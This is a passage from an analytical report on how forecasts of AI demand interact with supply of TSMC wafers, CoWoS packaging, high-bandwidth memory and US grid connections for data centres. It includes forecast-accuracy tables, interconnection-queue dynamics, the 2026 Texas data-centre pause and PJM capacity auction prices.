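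Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX launched Terafab because they doubted that existing chipmakers would build enough capacity. They plan to start at 100,000 wafers a month and grow to a million, a level that took TSMC 37 years to reach, according to Culpium. Wei dismissed the idea in April. Six months later he was discussing with Terafab whether TSMC could use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC would run any plant they shared, as 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. TSMC's experience might help such a plant increase production faster. But if work on it started at the end of 2026, the first wafers would still come between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, by Wei's figures.

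In July, Wei expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he did not rule out a dip along the way. In October he said he could not tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow. A fab that TSMC starts from bare ground in October 2026 will reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031, at the end of the period his July forecast covered or after it, when the market may look different. TSMC has kept some freedom to scale back or delay its latest $100 billion investment in Arizona by declining to give a schedule, which Wei said would depend on the market, but it has much less freedom to do so with fabs already under construction.

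## Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory

An AI chip consists of several pieces of silicon in one package. One or more processors, cut from a leading-edge wafer, sit beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which feed them data. TSMC joins the pieces using a method called *CoWoS* (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A processor cannot be used for AI without both memory and packaging, so a shortage of either limits chip output no matter how many wafers TSMC makes.

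Packaging was the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and memory became the tighter limit during 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. Packaging recovered sooner largely because TSMC can build and equip a packaging plant within two years, while making more memory overall requires new chip factories.

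### How CoWoS works and why it can grow quickly

The processor and the memory exchange data over thousands of fine wires, which are too close together to be made in the base under an ordinary chip. CoWoS therefore puts a thin layer of silicon wiring, called an *interposer*, between the chips and the base. *TSMC Reportedly Expands Outsourcing of Key CoWoS Front-End Step to OSATs* (2026), from the news service of the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, describes two steps. The packager first attaches the chips to the interposer (chip-on-wafer), then bonds the interposer to the base (wafer-on-substrate). Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers a month.

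An interposer carries wiring rather than tiny transistors, so packagers can make it with older, coarser tools than a leading-edge processor needs, and they don't have to wait for extreme ultraviolet machines. Packaging plants are also faster to build than wafer fabs, which take two to three years. TrendForce's *TSMC Set to Expand CoWoS Capacity to Record 75,000 Wafers in 2025* (2025) reports that Jun He, TSMC's vice-president for advanced packaging, said a CoWoS plant used to take three to five years to build and now takes one and a half to two.

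Buying an existing building saves more time. TSMC bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) cites an estimate that the factory has room to process 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, at least as many as all of TSMC's CoWoS lines together could process at the end of 2024. TSMC began moving tools into the factory in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS-L/ S Reportedly Fully Booked, OSAT Partners Step up* (2025).

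Once the building is ready, the remaining wait is for tools. In March 2024, TSMC ordered a batch for delivery in the fourth quarter, seven to nine months later (TrendForce, 2024). The wait can grow when demand is strong. *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026) reports that it had grown from between three and six months to as long as eight. TSMC had stopped bargaining for discounts and was paying existing prices, apparently because it cared more about timely delivery.

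Other companies can add capacity too. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States, which package chips for other manufacturers, have long done the wafer-on-substrate step under licence from TSMC. In August 2026 TrendForce relayed a report that TSMC would also outsource much more of the chip-on-wafer step to them. Some customers had already arranged packaging without TSMC. With backing from AMD and others, ASE and its subsidiary SPIL were building their own chip-on-wafer lines, where chip designers could send wafers bought from TSMC. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) estimates 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of new capacity at outside packagers, on top of 120,000 to 140,000 at TSMC.

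Intel's EMIB-T, a substitute for TSMC's CoWoS packaging, replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the base. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* cites Taiwanese analysts' estimates that Intel will supply the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The same estimates put TSMC's capacity at 260,000 a month by the end of 2028, so Intel could ease a shortage but not end a severe one. In October 2026, TSMC's CEO, Wei, hinted that the company would help customers who chose Intel's method but could not get enough supply, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

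TSMC's CoWoS capacity was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and is expected to reach about 130,000 at the end of 2026, roughly a ninefold increase in three years. Its combined 5- and 3-nanometre wafer capacity was due to grow only 2.4-fold in the four years from 2022.

### Checking the 2024 forecasts

Packaging capacity can respond to forecasts within two years, so packaging forecasts are a useful test of how the effect of forecasts on their own outcomes grows as they look further ahead. In October 2024, TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* relayed a projection that TSMC's CoWoS capacity would reach 65,000 wafers a month in 2025 and at least 80,000 in 2026. In December 2025, TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times, reported that capacity was 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month and that TSMC aimed to reach up to 120,000 to 130,000 by the end of 2026.

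These figures are roughly comparable because they all count only TSMC's own wafers, not those of outside packagers. The 2024 projection is for an unspecified month of 2025, but DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper with a research arm, had projected the same 65,000 for the end of 2025 in August 2024.

The outcomes are uncertain because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so both the forecasts and the later figures come from analysts and unnamed people in the industry. For the end of 2025, 75,000 is a reasonable estimate because it is the lowest figure in the December report and the top of Epoch AI's range of 65,000 to 75,000. The outcome for the end of 2026 is not yet known, but 130,000 falls within the ranges that TrendForce relayed in December, June and August.

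Tom's Hardware mentions a lower figure for 2026, just over 106,000, which is probably an average for the year. If capacity rose steadily from 75,000–80,000 in December 2025 to 130,000–140,000 in December 2026, the average would be about 106,000.

Other forecasts from the same months differed widely. TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024), published within weeks of the 65,000 figure, forecast 80,000 for 2025. For 2026 it forecast 100,000 to 120,000, or possibly 140,000 to 150,000 if urgent orders continued. Nenni's *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026* gave ranges for both years at the end of December, and SemiMedia reported a forecast for 2025 from the bank Citi. The percentages below show how far capacity ended above or below each forecast, using the midpoint of any range.

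| Forecast | End of 2025 | Outcome (75,000) | End of 2026 | Expected outcome (130,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechPowerUp, October 2024 | 65,000 | 15% above | at least 80,000 | 63% above |
| TrendForce, October 2024 | 80,000 | 6% below | 100,000–120,000 | 18% above |
| TrendForce, December 2024 | 70,000 | 7% above | 90,000 | 44% above |
| Nenni, December 2024 | 65,000–75,000 | 7% above | 90,000–110,000 | 30% above |
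| Citi, via SemiMedia, 2024 | 90,000–100,000 | 21% below | none | |

The forecasts were off by an average of 11% for the end of 2025 and 39% for the end of 2026. Some one-year forecasts were too high and others too low, but all four two-year forecasts were too low, except for the faster scenario in TrendForce's October report (140,000 to 150,000), which was about 10% too high.

Forecast errors normally grow over longer periods, but if TechPowerUp's first-year error of 15% had repeated in the second year, capacity would have ended 33% above the forecast instead of 63%. The projection was for "at least" 80,000, so it was not strictly wrong.

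### How much of the error was investment?

The 10,000-wafer miss for 2025 looks like ordinary forecasting error. TrendForce's October report gave a figure that was too high, so capacity could exceed 65,000 without TSMC reacting to anything new. By 2 January 2025, industry sources were predicting 75,000. TSMC had placed most of the relevant tool orders by then, and suppliers' delivery schedules for 2025 were essentially full.

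Customers' orders, which are also forecasts when supply is short, were an unreliable guide as well. In March 2025 TrendForce attributed a recent adjustment of CoWoS capacity to customers who had booked more than they needed, though it found TSMC's expansion plans largely unchanged.

For 2026, the best evidence that investment changed the outcome is TSMC's plan. In May 2024 the company said it would expand CoWoS capacity by more than 60% a year until at least 2026 (AnandTech, 2024). At 60% a year, the 13,000–16,000 wafers of capacity at the end of 2023 would grow to 53,000–66,000 by the end of 2026. The expected outcome is at least twice that. "More than 60%" may have been a cautious figure, but a gap this large is unlikely to be accidental, so TSMC must have decided to build more than it had planned.

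Later forecasts suggest that TSMC decided on most of the extra capacity after June 2025. That month, DIGITIMES still expected only 88,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. In December, it reported that TSMC and its competitors had raised their 2026 plans because of surging demand for AI chips. Expected capacity has since risen to 130,000 wafers a month, 50,000 more than the 2024 forecast of 80,000. The rise since June accounts for 42,000 of that difference.

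Investment after June 2025 can therefore explain at most about five sixths of the miss. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 42,000 wafers may be capacity that TSMC had already planned and DIGITIMES did not know about. TrendForce's October 2024 report had mentioned a possible 140,000 to 150,000 wafers.

TSMC could respond within 18 months because it already had the floor space. It had committed to the Innolux building but had not settled how much of it to use for CoWoS. In December 2024, Commercial Times expected TSMC to divide the building among several packaging methods. When demand surged, TSMC could fill the floor with CoWoS tools without waiting for construction.

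Estimates for the end of 2026 have hardly moved since December 2025. The midpoint of the reported range rose 8% by August, from 125,000 to 135,000 wafers, although by July TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment of all kinds as it had first estimated. Much of the new packaging investment will add capacity in 2027. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, relayed market talk of that figure in July, and by autumn industry estimates put the target at 227,000.

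Even where investment explains the forecast error, published forecasts may not have caused the investment. TSMC responds to firm orders and its own estimates of demand, and there is no sign that it built more because a newspaper predicted 80,000 wafers. AI forecasts could have influenced it indirectly, by persuading cloud companies to order more chips, but this effect also could not have exceeded the 42,000 wafers.

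### The shortage that DIGITIMES thought unlikely

In June 2025, DIGITIMES considered a packaging shortage in 2026 relatively unlikely. It expected US export restrictions to cut sales of AI chips to China sharply while TSMC, Amkor and the Chinese packager SJ Semiconductor added capacity. A year later, investors quoted by TrendForce estimated that supply was about 20% below demand and expected the gap to narrow to 10% by the end of 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still reported a shortage in September.

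TSMC's packaging output is ahead of DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026. The forecast was for 1.31 million wafers of CoWoS and similar packaging worldwide, with other companies' methods accounting for 28%, which leaves about 945,000 wafers for TSMC. At an average of 106,000 wafers a month, TSMC will process about 1.27 million, a third more than forecast. If that meets only 80% of demand, customers want about 1.6 million.

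DIGITIMES therefore underestimated demand far more than supply. Customers want about two thirds more packaging than it thought would be enough. Some of these orders may be duplicate or inflated, since customers have overbooked before and have good reason to do so again. But even if that were true of a fifth of the 1.6 million wafers, the remaining demand would still be a third above what DIGITIMES expected TSMC to supply.

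The shortage would have been much worse if TSMC had believed the mistaken June forecast and stopped at 88,000 wafers a month, because the company would have met only about 60% of the demand that appeared. A forecast of ample supply can cause a shortage if suppliers believe it and stop adding capacity.

### Why high-bandwidth memory uses so much silicon

Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. They start with DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. They thin the DRAM chips, stack them and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon.

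Borecraft's *Taiwan semiconductor packaging revenue tracker* (2026) cites an estimate by Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis that HBM takes about three times as much silicon per byte as ordinary memory. The vertical wires and the extra circuits for fast data transfer take up space that would otherwise store data. Stacking also wastes chips, because one bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If each of 12 layers goes on correctly 98% of the time, 78% of the stacks work.

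Borecraft, a small blog, concludes that HBM uses nearly 30% of memory wafers when it makes up 10% of output. The correct figure is 25%. HBM needs three times as much silicon per byte as ordinary memory, so in every 100 bytes of output, the 10 bytes of HBM use as much silicon as 30 ordinary bytes. The other 90 bytes bring the total to 120, and HBM's share is 30 of that.

Memory makers can produce more HBM without a new factory by switching wafers from ordinary memory, but they give up three bytes of ordinary memory for each extra byte of HBM. Suppose they raise HBM's share of wafers from 25% to 30%. HBM output rises by a fifth, and ordinary memory falls from 75% of wafers to 70%, a drop of about 7%. If buyers of ordinary memory cut their purchases by 0.5% for each 1% rise in price, its price has to rise by about 15%.

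Such reallocation helped HBM grow quickly. Micron estimated that the world HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Part of the increase came from newer, more expensive generations of HBM, so the number of bytes sold grew less than revenue.

Ordinary memory became scarce and its price rose sharply. At the start of 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM, which large buyers negotiate with the makers, would rise by 55% to 60% in the first quarter. In February it raised the forecast to between 90% and 95%. Winbond, a Taiwanese maker of ordinary memory, had 91% more revenue in the first quarter than a year earlier. Its factories were full, leaving it little more to sell, so higher prices probably account for much of the increase.

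Making more of both kinds of memory requires new factories, which take about as long to build as TSMC's. Memory makers also need cleanrooms, and extreme ultraviolet machines for their newest chips. SK Hynix's board approved the first factory at its Yongin site, south of Seoul, in July 2024 and scheduled its completion for May 2027. A forecast of strong AI demand can therefore raise HBM output within months but can't raise total memory output for about three years.

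### Where AI companies can outbid other buyers

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. It estimated the supply of wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from these processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaling up to include other manufacturers. It measured HBM in dollars and took CoWoS capacity from the same kind of unofficial figures as the forecasts above. It calculated the four companies' use by multiplying estimated chip production by the amount of each component in a chip.

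The shares are therefore approximate, but the contrast is far too large to result from errors in wafer prices. Outbidding other buyers could also raise the four companies' supply of wafers by a much larger percentage than their supply of CoWoS capacity. If they used exactly 90% of CoWoS capacity, taking all the rest would raise their supply by only 11%. With 12% of the wafers, they could double their supply by taking about a seventh of what everyone else used.

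In 2025 AI companies had little reason to take wafers from other customers, because packaging and memory were scarce and extra processors were useless without them. By 2026 wafers were scarce too, but AI already used most of the 3-nanometre output, so the companies could no longer double their supply by taking a small part of other customers' share.

Until the end of 2024, Chinese customers were the other large group of HBM buyers. In December alone, Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks, worth some $1.4 billion. That equals almost a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for world HBM sales in the whole quarter. New US export controls then closed off most of the Chinese market, and the four American companies' share of HBM jumped. Within months, the controls had redirected an amount of memory that would have taken years to add by building new capacity.

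A high share does not prove that an input is the binding limit. In Epoch AI's data, the four companies' share of CoWoS fell from nearly all to about 80–85% as TSMC expanded in 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that packaging had become easier to get. But in December 2025 TrendForce relayed reports that customers had booked all of TSMC's CoWoS lines. Other chip designers may have taken a larger part of a supply that was still too small.

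Memory was in shorter supply by then. The four companies used nearly all the HBM available in the second half of 2025, and newer chips needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its older H200. HBM's share of the four companies' spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds at the end of 2025.

In 2026, memory, packaging and 3-nanometre wafers were all in short supply. On investors' assumptions, TSMC could meet 67% to 77% of demand for wafers and about 80% of demand for packaging. This suggests that packaging was slightly less scarce, but the estimates come from different people and may count demand differently. Still, more packaging alone would probably have produced few extra AI chips that year. TSMC sells both wafers and packaging and has little reason to expand one far beyond the other.

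### Will the memory shortage last until 2030?

SK Hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. There is reason to doubt this, because memory makers have repeatedly built too much capacity in good years and lost heavily afterwards.

They did so most recently in 2022 and 2023. Sales of computers and phones had boomed during the pandemic, and memory makers had expanded. When sales fell, the new capacity was already running. Micron's revenue dropped from $30.8 billion in its 2022 financial year to $15.5 billion in 2023, when it lost $5.8 billion. SK Hynix went from an operating profit of 6.8 trillion won in 2022 to an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. Samsung's chip division lost 14.9 trillion won (about $11 billion) that year.

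The losses led memory makers to cut construction. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Factories delayed in those years could have been producing by 2025 or 2026, when AI companies were competing for limited supplies of HBM. This sequence fits the cobweb model well, in which low prices discourage the investment that would have prevented the next shortage.

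The current boom may end less badly for memory makers because their customers would bear some of the loss if demand collapsed. According to Epoch AI, large buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the extreme ultraviolet machines in them. Cloud companies have also signed long-term supply agreements. But these arrangements make it easier for SK Hynix to build, and the extra capacity would still be there in a glut.

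SK Hynix's forecast extends well beyond the time the industry needs to add capacity. If Samsung and Micron believe it and approve new factories in late 2026, the buildings will be ready around the end of 2029, at the pace planned for Yongin. Projects that are further along will finish sooner. New construction can do little to end the shortage before about 2028 but could add enough capacity by 2030 to make the forecast wrong, so the forecast is much more reliable for the next two years than for the final two years it covers.

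A fall in AI demand could end the shortage without any new factories. If memory makers use 25% of their wafers for HBM and move half of those back to ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory rises by 17%. If demand responds to price as weakly as assumed earlier, the price would fall by about 27%. Some of the equipment for stacking HBM would stand idle, but the wafer lines could switch within months, so bad news about AI would soon lower memory prices for phone and laptop makers.

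## Connecting power plants and data centres to the US grid

Most American data centres take their electricity from the public grid. Before a large one can start up, engineers have to check that the surrounding power lines and plants can meet its demand. A new power plant needs a similar check before it can supply the grid. Projects waiting for these checks and for permission to connect are on a list that grid operators call an *interconnection queue*. Power plants and large users wait in separate queues.

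The power that joins the grid over the next two years depends mostly on requests that developers filed years ago, so a new forecast barely changes it. The number of requests can jump within months, because a place in the queue is cheap compared with the value of a connection. Anyone who uses requests to estimate future demand is therefore likely to overestimate it greatly.

### How a power plant joins the grid

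The developer of a power plant first sends the grid operator a request to connect, with a deposit and evidence that it controls the site. The operator's engineers simulate the grid with the new plant running and look for lines and transformers that it would overload. They work out which upgrades the plant needs and how much of the cost its developer must pay. If the developer accepts, it signs an interconnection agreement, which sets out the costs and each side's duties. The developer then builds the plant, and the grid company builds the upgrades.

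Developers can withdraw at any point. The American Public Power Association reports that by the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, and 13% was running. More than 40% drop out even after signing an agreement.

Withdrawals slow the projects that remain. Suppose three plants share a $90 million upgrade and each owes $30 million. If one drops out, the other two owe $45 million each, which may lead another to withdraw. The operator would then have to study the last plant again, since it may not need the upgrade at all. Developers who were never likely to build can therefore delay those who are ready.

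Power plants completed in the first half of 2026 took a median of 4.8 years from requesting a grid connection to operating, down from 5.5 years for those completed in 2025. These figures come from *Queues Are Healing* (2026), an analysis by Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks the connection queues. Developers withdrew 733 gigawatts (GW) of proposed capacity in 2025. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The withdrawals removed roughly a third of the queue, but it shrank by only 13% because new requests replaced more than half of the capacity that left. At the end of June 2026, 1,919 GW was still waiting.

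The median is a poor guide to how long a request made today will take. Interconnection.fyi groups plants by the year they start operating, so half of those completed in early 2026 had applied before about mid-2021, under older rules and more than a year before ChatGPT launched. The median also leaves out every plant that withdrew and includes time developers spent on finance, permits and construction.

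Such a median reacts slowly when waits change. Suppose the same number of plants apply each year, and that those applying up to 2023 take five years to complete while those applying from 2024 take two. All the plants completed in 2025 took five years. From 2026 to 2028, half of the completed plants took five years and half took two. The completed plants don't all show the shorter wait until 2029, five years after the improvement.

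More recent evidence suggests that the studies have become faster. An official of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, said in October 2026 that the process could now take a generator 375 days at best and about two years or more at worst, according to The Vanguard USA's *FERC tells NRC of 224 GW demand jump led by data centers* (2026). PJM, the grid operator for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, D.C., expects to take one to two years to issue an agreement. The median wait for an agreement was well over three years in 2025. PJM's estimate covers only the time until the agreement is signed, and the official's figures probably do too, so construction would take additional time.

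### How a data centre joins the grid

A data-centre developer normally applies to the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its substations and lines can carry the load, estimates the cost of upgrades and asks for money or guarantees. After both sides sign an agreement, the utility builds the upgrades and switches on the supply, often in stages as the buildings are finished. The rules differ between states and utilities, and many were written when few customers needed as much power as a small city.

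In 2025, Texas changed its grid connection rules for electricity users of 75 MW or more through Senate Bill 6, as POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) explains. These users must show that they control a site and commit money before the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, will study their project. They must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas but not those in other states, so a company that files the same project in Texas and Ohio can still appear in both queues.

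ERCOT planned to study these projects in groups, starting with Batch Zero. To be included, most developers had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus, by July 24, 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under draft state rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer who withdraws would get back only 20% of the security left after paying the utility's costs. Withdrawing a 1 GW campus would therefore cost its developer at least $40 million.

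This is still small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a campus full of chips costs. If a connection is worth $1 billion to a developer, risking $40 million makes sense whenever the chance of getting it is above about 4%. The fee will discourage people who hold land hoping to resell it, but a large AI company can easily afford to keep places in several queues and decide later which to use.

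### Why requests react at once

The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026, ERCOT's queue for large users held more than 1,800 projects requesting over 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. ERCOT's record peak demand, set that July, is 91 GW. LeoDex's *Texas ends data center subsidies, demands grid infrastructure funding*, an article from a news aggregator, reports that requests grew by 270% in 2025 alone.

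Few people in charge of the Texas grid believe that most of the projects in the queue will be built. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that much of the load would not come, as Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*. Epoch AI estimates that the six buildings Oracle had taken over by September at its AI campus in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 618 MW. The data-centre requests in the queue add up to nearly 700 times that.

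A forecast of strong AI demand makes a grid connection more valuable, so developers request connections straight away. A forecast of long waits has the same effect. Developers who expect the grid to run short apply early and in several places, which lengthens the wait even if the supply of power hasn't changed. The forecast partly fulfils itself, much like the rumour that starts the bank run in Merton's example.

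Power-plant developers have reacted too. According to Interconnection.fyi, the capacity of gas plants in the queue rose from about 184 GW at the end of 2024 to 305 GW in June 2026. Gas developers have reason to join the queue early because turbines also take years to arrive. Gas projects are completed more often than wind, solar or battery projects, so more of this added capacity will probably be built than if the same increase had come from solar requests. But a project that joined the queue in 2025 is unlikely to generate electricity before the end of the decade.

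### How requests become demand forecasts

Power plants and lines take so long to build that utilities have to estimate demand many years ahead. They can estimate demand from homes and shops by extrapolating from population and past use, but for data centres they rely largely on what developers tell them and decide how much of it to believe. Grid operators add up the utilities' figures and make their own adjustments, and national forecasts build on the results. Speculative requests from developers that utilities include in their estimates can therefore remain in the national forecasts.

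ERCOT's April forecast showed more growth in demand than its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, expected. Two months earlier, Texas regulators had set minimum standards for the information a utility must supply before ERCOT counts a large new user in its forecast. These standards should remove the most speculative requests, but they can't show whether a company that has paid for two sites intends to build on both.

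The forecast depends heavily on the share of queued projects assumed to be built. If 13% of the data-centre capacity in the Texas queue were built, the same share as for power plants in the past, it would add about 55 GW of demand, three fifths of the state's record peak. At 18%, it would add about 77 GW. An error of five percentage points in the assumed share changes the forecast by almost a quarter of the record peak. The past rate for power plants may also be a poor guide, because data-centre developers can file duplicate requests much more easily than power-plant developers, who may need a gas pipeline or a windy site.

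National forecasts have risen quickly. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, expects summer peak demand in the US to grow by 224 GW over ten years, mostly because of data centres. That is about 90 GW, or almost 70%, more growth than in its previous forecast. PJM expected its peak to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, including 30 GW from data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

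These numbers are weaker support for AI forecasts than they appear. An AI company that believes in fast growth requests grid connections, a utility counts those requests, and a national body includes the utility's estimate in its forecast. An investor who treats the national forecast as independent confirmation that AI will grow is counting the same belief twice.

Utilities can also miss real demand. FERC found that some large users in PJM's region might have been missing from the forecasts entirely, according to The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (2026). So scaling down every utility forecast would be a mistake.

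### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to connect in Texas and paused approvals until it was complete. ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. Abbott wrote that the queue was more than five times the state's record demand and warned that such growth could endanger the grid.

Requests for projects that may never be built therefore helped to delay projects that were ready to go ahead. The queue acted as a self-defeating forecast, because its size alarmed the governor into restricting the growth it seemed to predict. The queue was not his only reason. He also complained that some data centres had ignored a state survey of their power and water use, and voters in both parties had been turning against the projects all year.

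The pause delayed requests for grid connections, but data centres that were already connected could keep running, and work on approved sites continued. Epoch AI estimates that the last two of Abilene's eight buildings came into service around November 1, three months into the pause. If the pause lasts, its main effect on computing power will come when the delayed projects would have opened. Developers could also avoid the pause by building in the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid or by generating all their own power on site, since the order did not clearly cover either case.

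In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. He lost the election on November 3, and later that month the state's environmental agency resumed normal permit reviews, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. ERCOT planned to finish the audit by December 10 and discuss it with regulators a week later. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January 2027, has promised her own moratorium.

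The audit could help separate serious projects from speculative ones, but outsiders may not learn which are which. By early December, 95% of the projects it covered had responded, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). Officials said in August that the pause could also change ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026).

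### Federal attempts to shorten the wait

FERC reformed the queue for power plants in 2023 with Order 2023. Grid operators had commonly studied projects one at a time, first come, first served. They now study projects in clusters and divide the cost of upgrades within each cluster. Developers must pay higher deposits and prove control of their sites earlier. In *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, Zhang and Talley (2026) credit these rules with making it too expensive for developers to apply everywhere and wait to see the results.

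Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 40 months for those that withdrew in 2024. This is encouraging because unviable projects now delay fewer others before they leave. Some of the fall may only reflect which projects faced a decision in those months. In May, for example, 126 projects left a cluster in the central United States after the results of its first study came out.

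Queues can shrink without more plants running. Seven regional operators cut their queues by a combined 460 GW between 2023 and 2026, according to Wilson (2026), but much of this came from removing old projects. PJM alone removed 353 in May 2026 because their developers had not reapplied under its new process.

The federal effort on data centres started later. In October 2025, the Department of Energy asked FERC to write rules for connecting large users, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered each of the six regional operators it regulates to defend its existing rules or propose new ones, rather than imposing a single national rule. Texas is outside this process because FERC does not regulate ERCOT's market in the same way.

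One aim was to handle requests for power within 90 days, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers*. The operators' replies, mostly filed in November, are less ambitious. PJM proposes to study data centres and new power plants in a single 12-month process, which it says should be twice as fast as its present one. It expects to accept the first applications in late November 2027. A developer who applies then will get the results around the end of 2028 and still have to wait for construction.

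FERC had not ruled on these proposals by the start of December. Even if it approves them all, a forecast published in late 2026 can add little through them to the power connected before 2029, except where an operator offers faster connections to users who accept interruptions.

### Connecting sooner by agreeing to brief cuts

Engineers build a grid to meet peak demand, such as on the hottest afternoon in July, so much of its capacity goes unused for most of the year. A data centre that can cut its power use at peak times could therefore connect without waiting for new power plants.

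*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Tyler Norris and co-authors, estimated how much new demand could fit in this way. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 areas that together account for 95% of the US peak. They treated each area's highest past demand in summer and in winter as its limit for that season. They then added a constant new load to every hour and cut it back whenever the total would have passed the limit. They increased the new load step by step until these cuts removed a chosen share of its yearly energy.

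| Share of yearly energy the new users give up | New load that fits | Hours a year with some reduction | Average length of a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A loss of 0.25% is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours a year. The loss is spread over 85 hours because most reductions are partial. In 88% of those hours, at least half of the new load could keep running. An operator could get through these hours by using batteries or backup generators, or by delaying work such as training a model.

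This 76 GW is slack in the small model at the start of this report, and it equals about a third of the growth that the national forecast expects over ten years. The true figure is probably lower, because Norris and his co-authors did not model whether power lines could carry electricity to a particular site, and they assumed that the plants which met past peaks would still be available. A data centre also needs a substation, which requires transformers, and these are scarce.

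Grid operators have started to offer data centres and other large users earlier connections if they agree to cut their power use when told to. PJM proposes three such services for data centres, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Customers would have to show that they could cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. A first failure would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second would end it. The operator for much of the central United States already offers large users a temporary service of up to seven years if they accept interruptions while they wait for a full connection.

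FERC has limited how far operators can force such terms on users. In October it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut off large users who had not brought matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM has asked for its new services to take effect on March 16, 2027. If FERC agrees, these services are the most likely way for a forecast published now to increase the power available to data centres in PJM's region within two years.

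Power-plant owners can also save time by taking over an existing connection. The Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa is preparing to restart with connection rights from a solar plant, and the Crane plant in Pennsylvania will use rights from a plant that burned gas and oil. These transfers don't increase the grid's total number of connections.

### What high prices can and can't bring forward

PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It first forecasts peak demand and adds a reserve, then buys capacity to cover the total. If the forecast goes up and few new plants are on offer, the price rises at once.

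| Year of supply, from June | Auction held | Price per MW per day | Notice before supply starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | December 2022 | $28.92 | about a year and a half |
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $269.92 | about 10 months |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $329.17 | about 10 months |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $333.44 | about a year and a half |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $325.00 | just under two years |

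At the latest price, a plant that PJM counts as 1,000 MW earns about $119 million a year for being available, compared with less than $11 million in 2024/25. Yet the July 2026 auction left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, according to PJM (2026). New plants and upgrades to old ones contributed 525 MW, equal to less than 8% of the shortfall. PJM does not expect the shortfall to cause blackouts by itself, but the grid will have smaller reserves.

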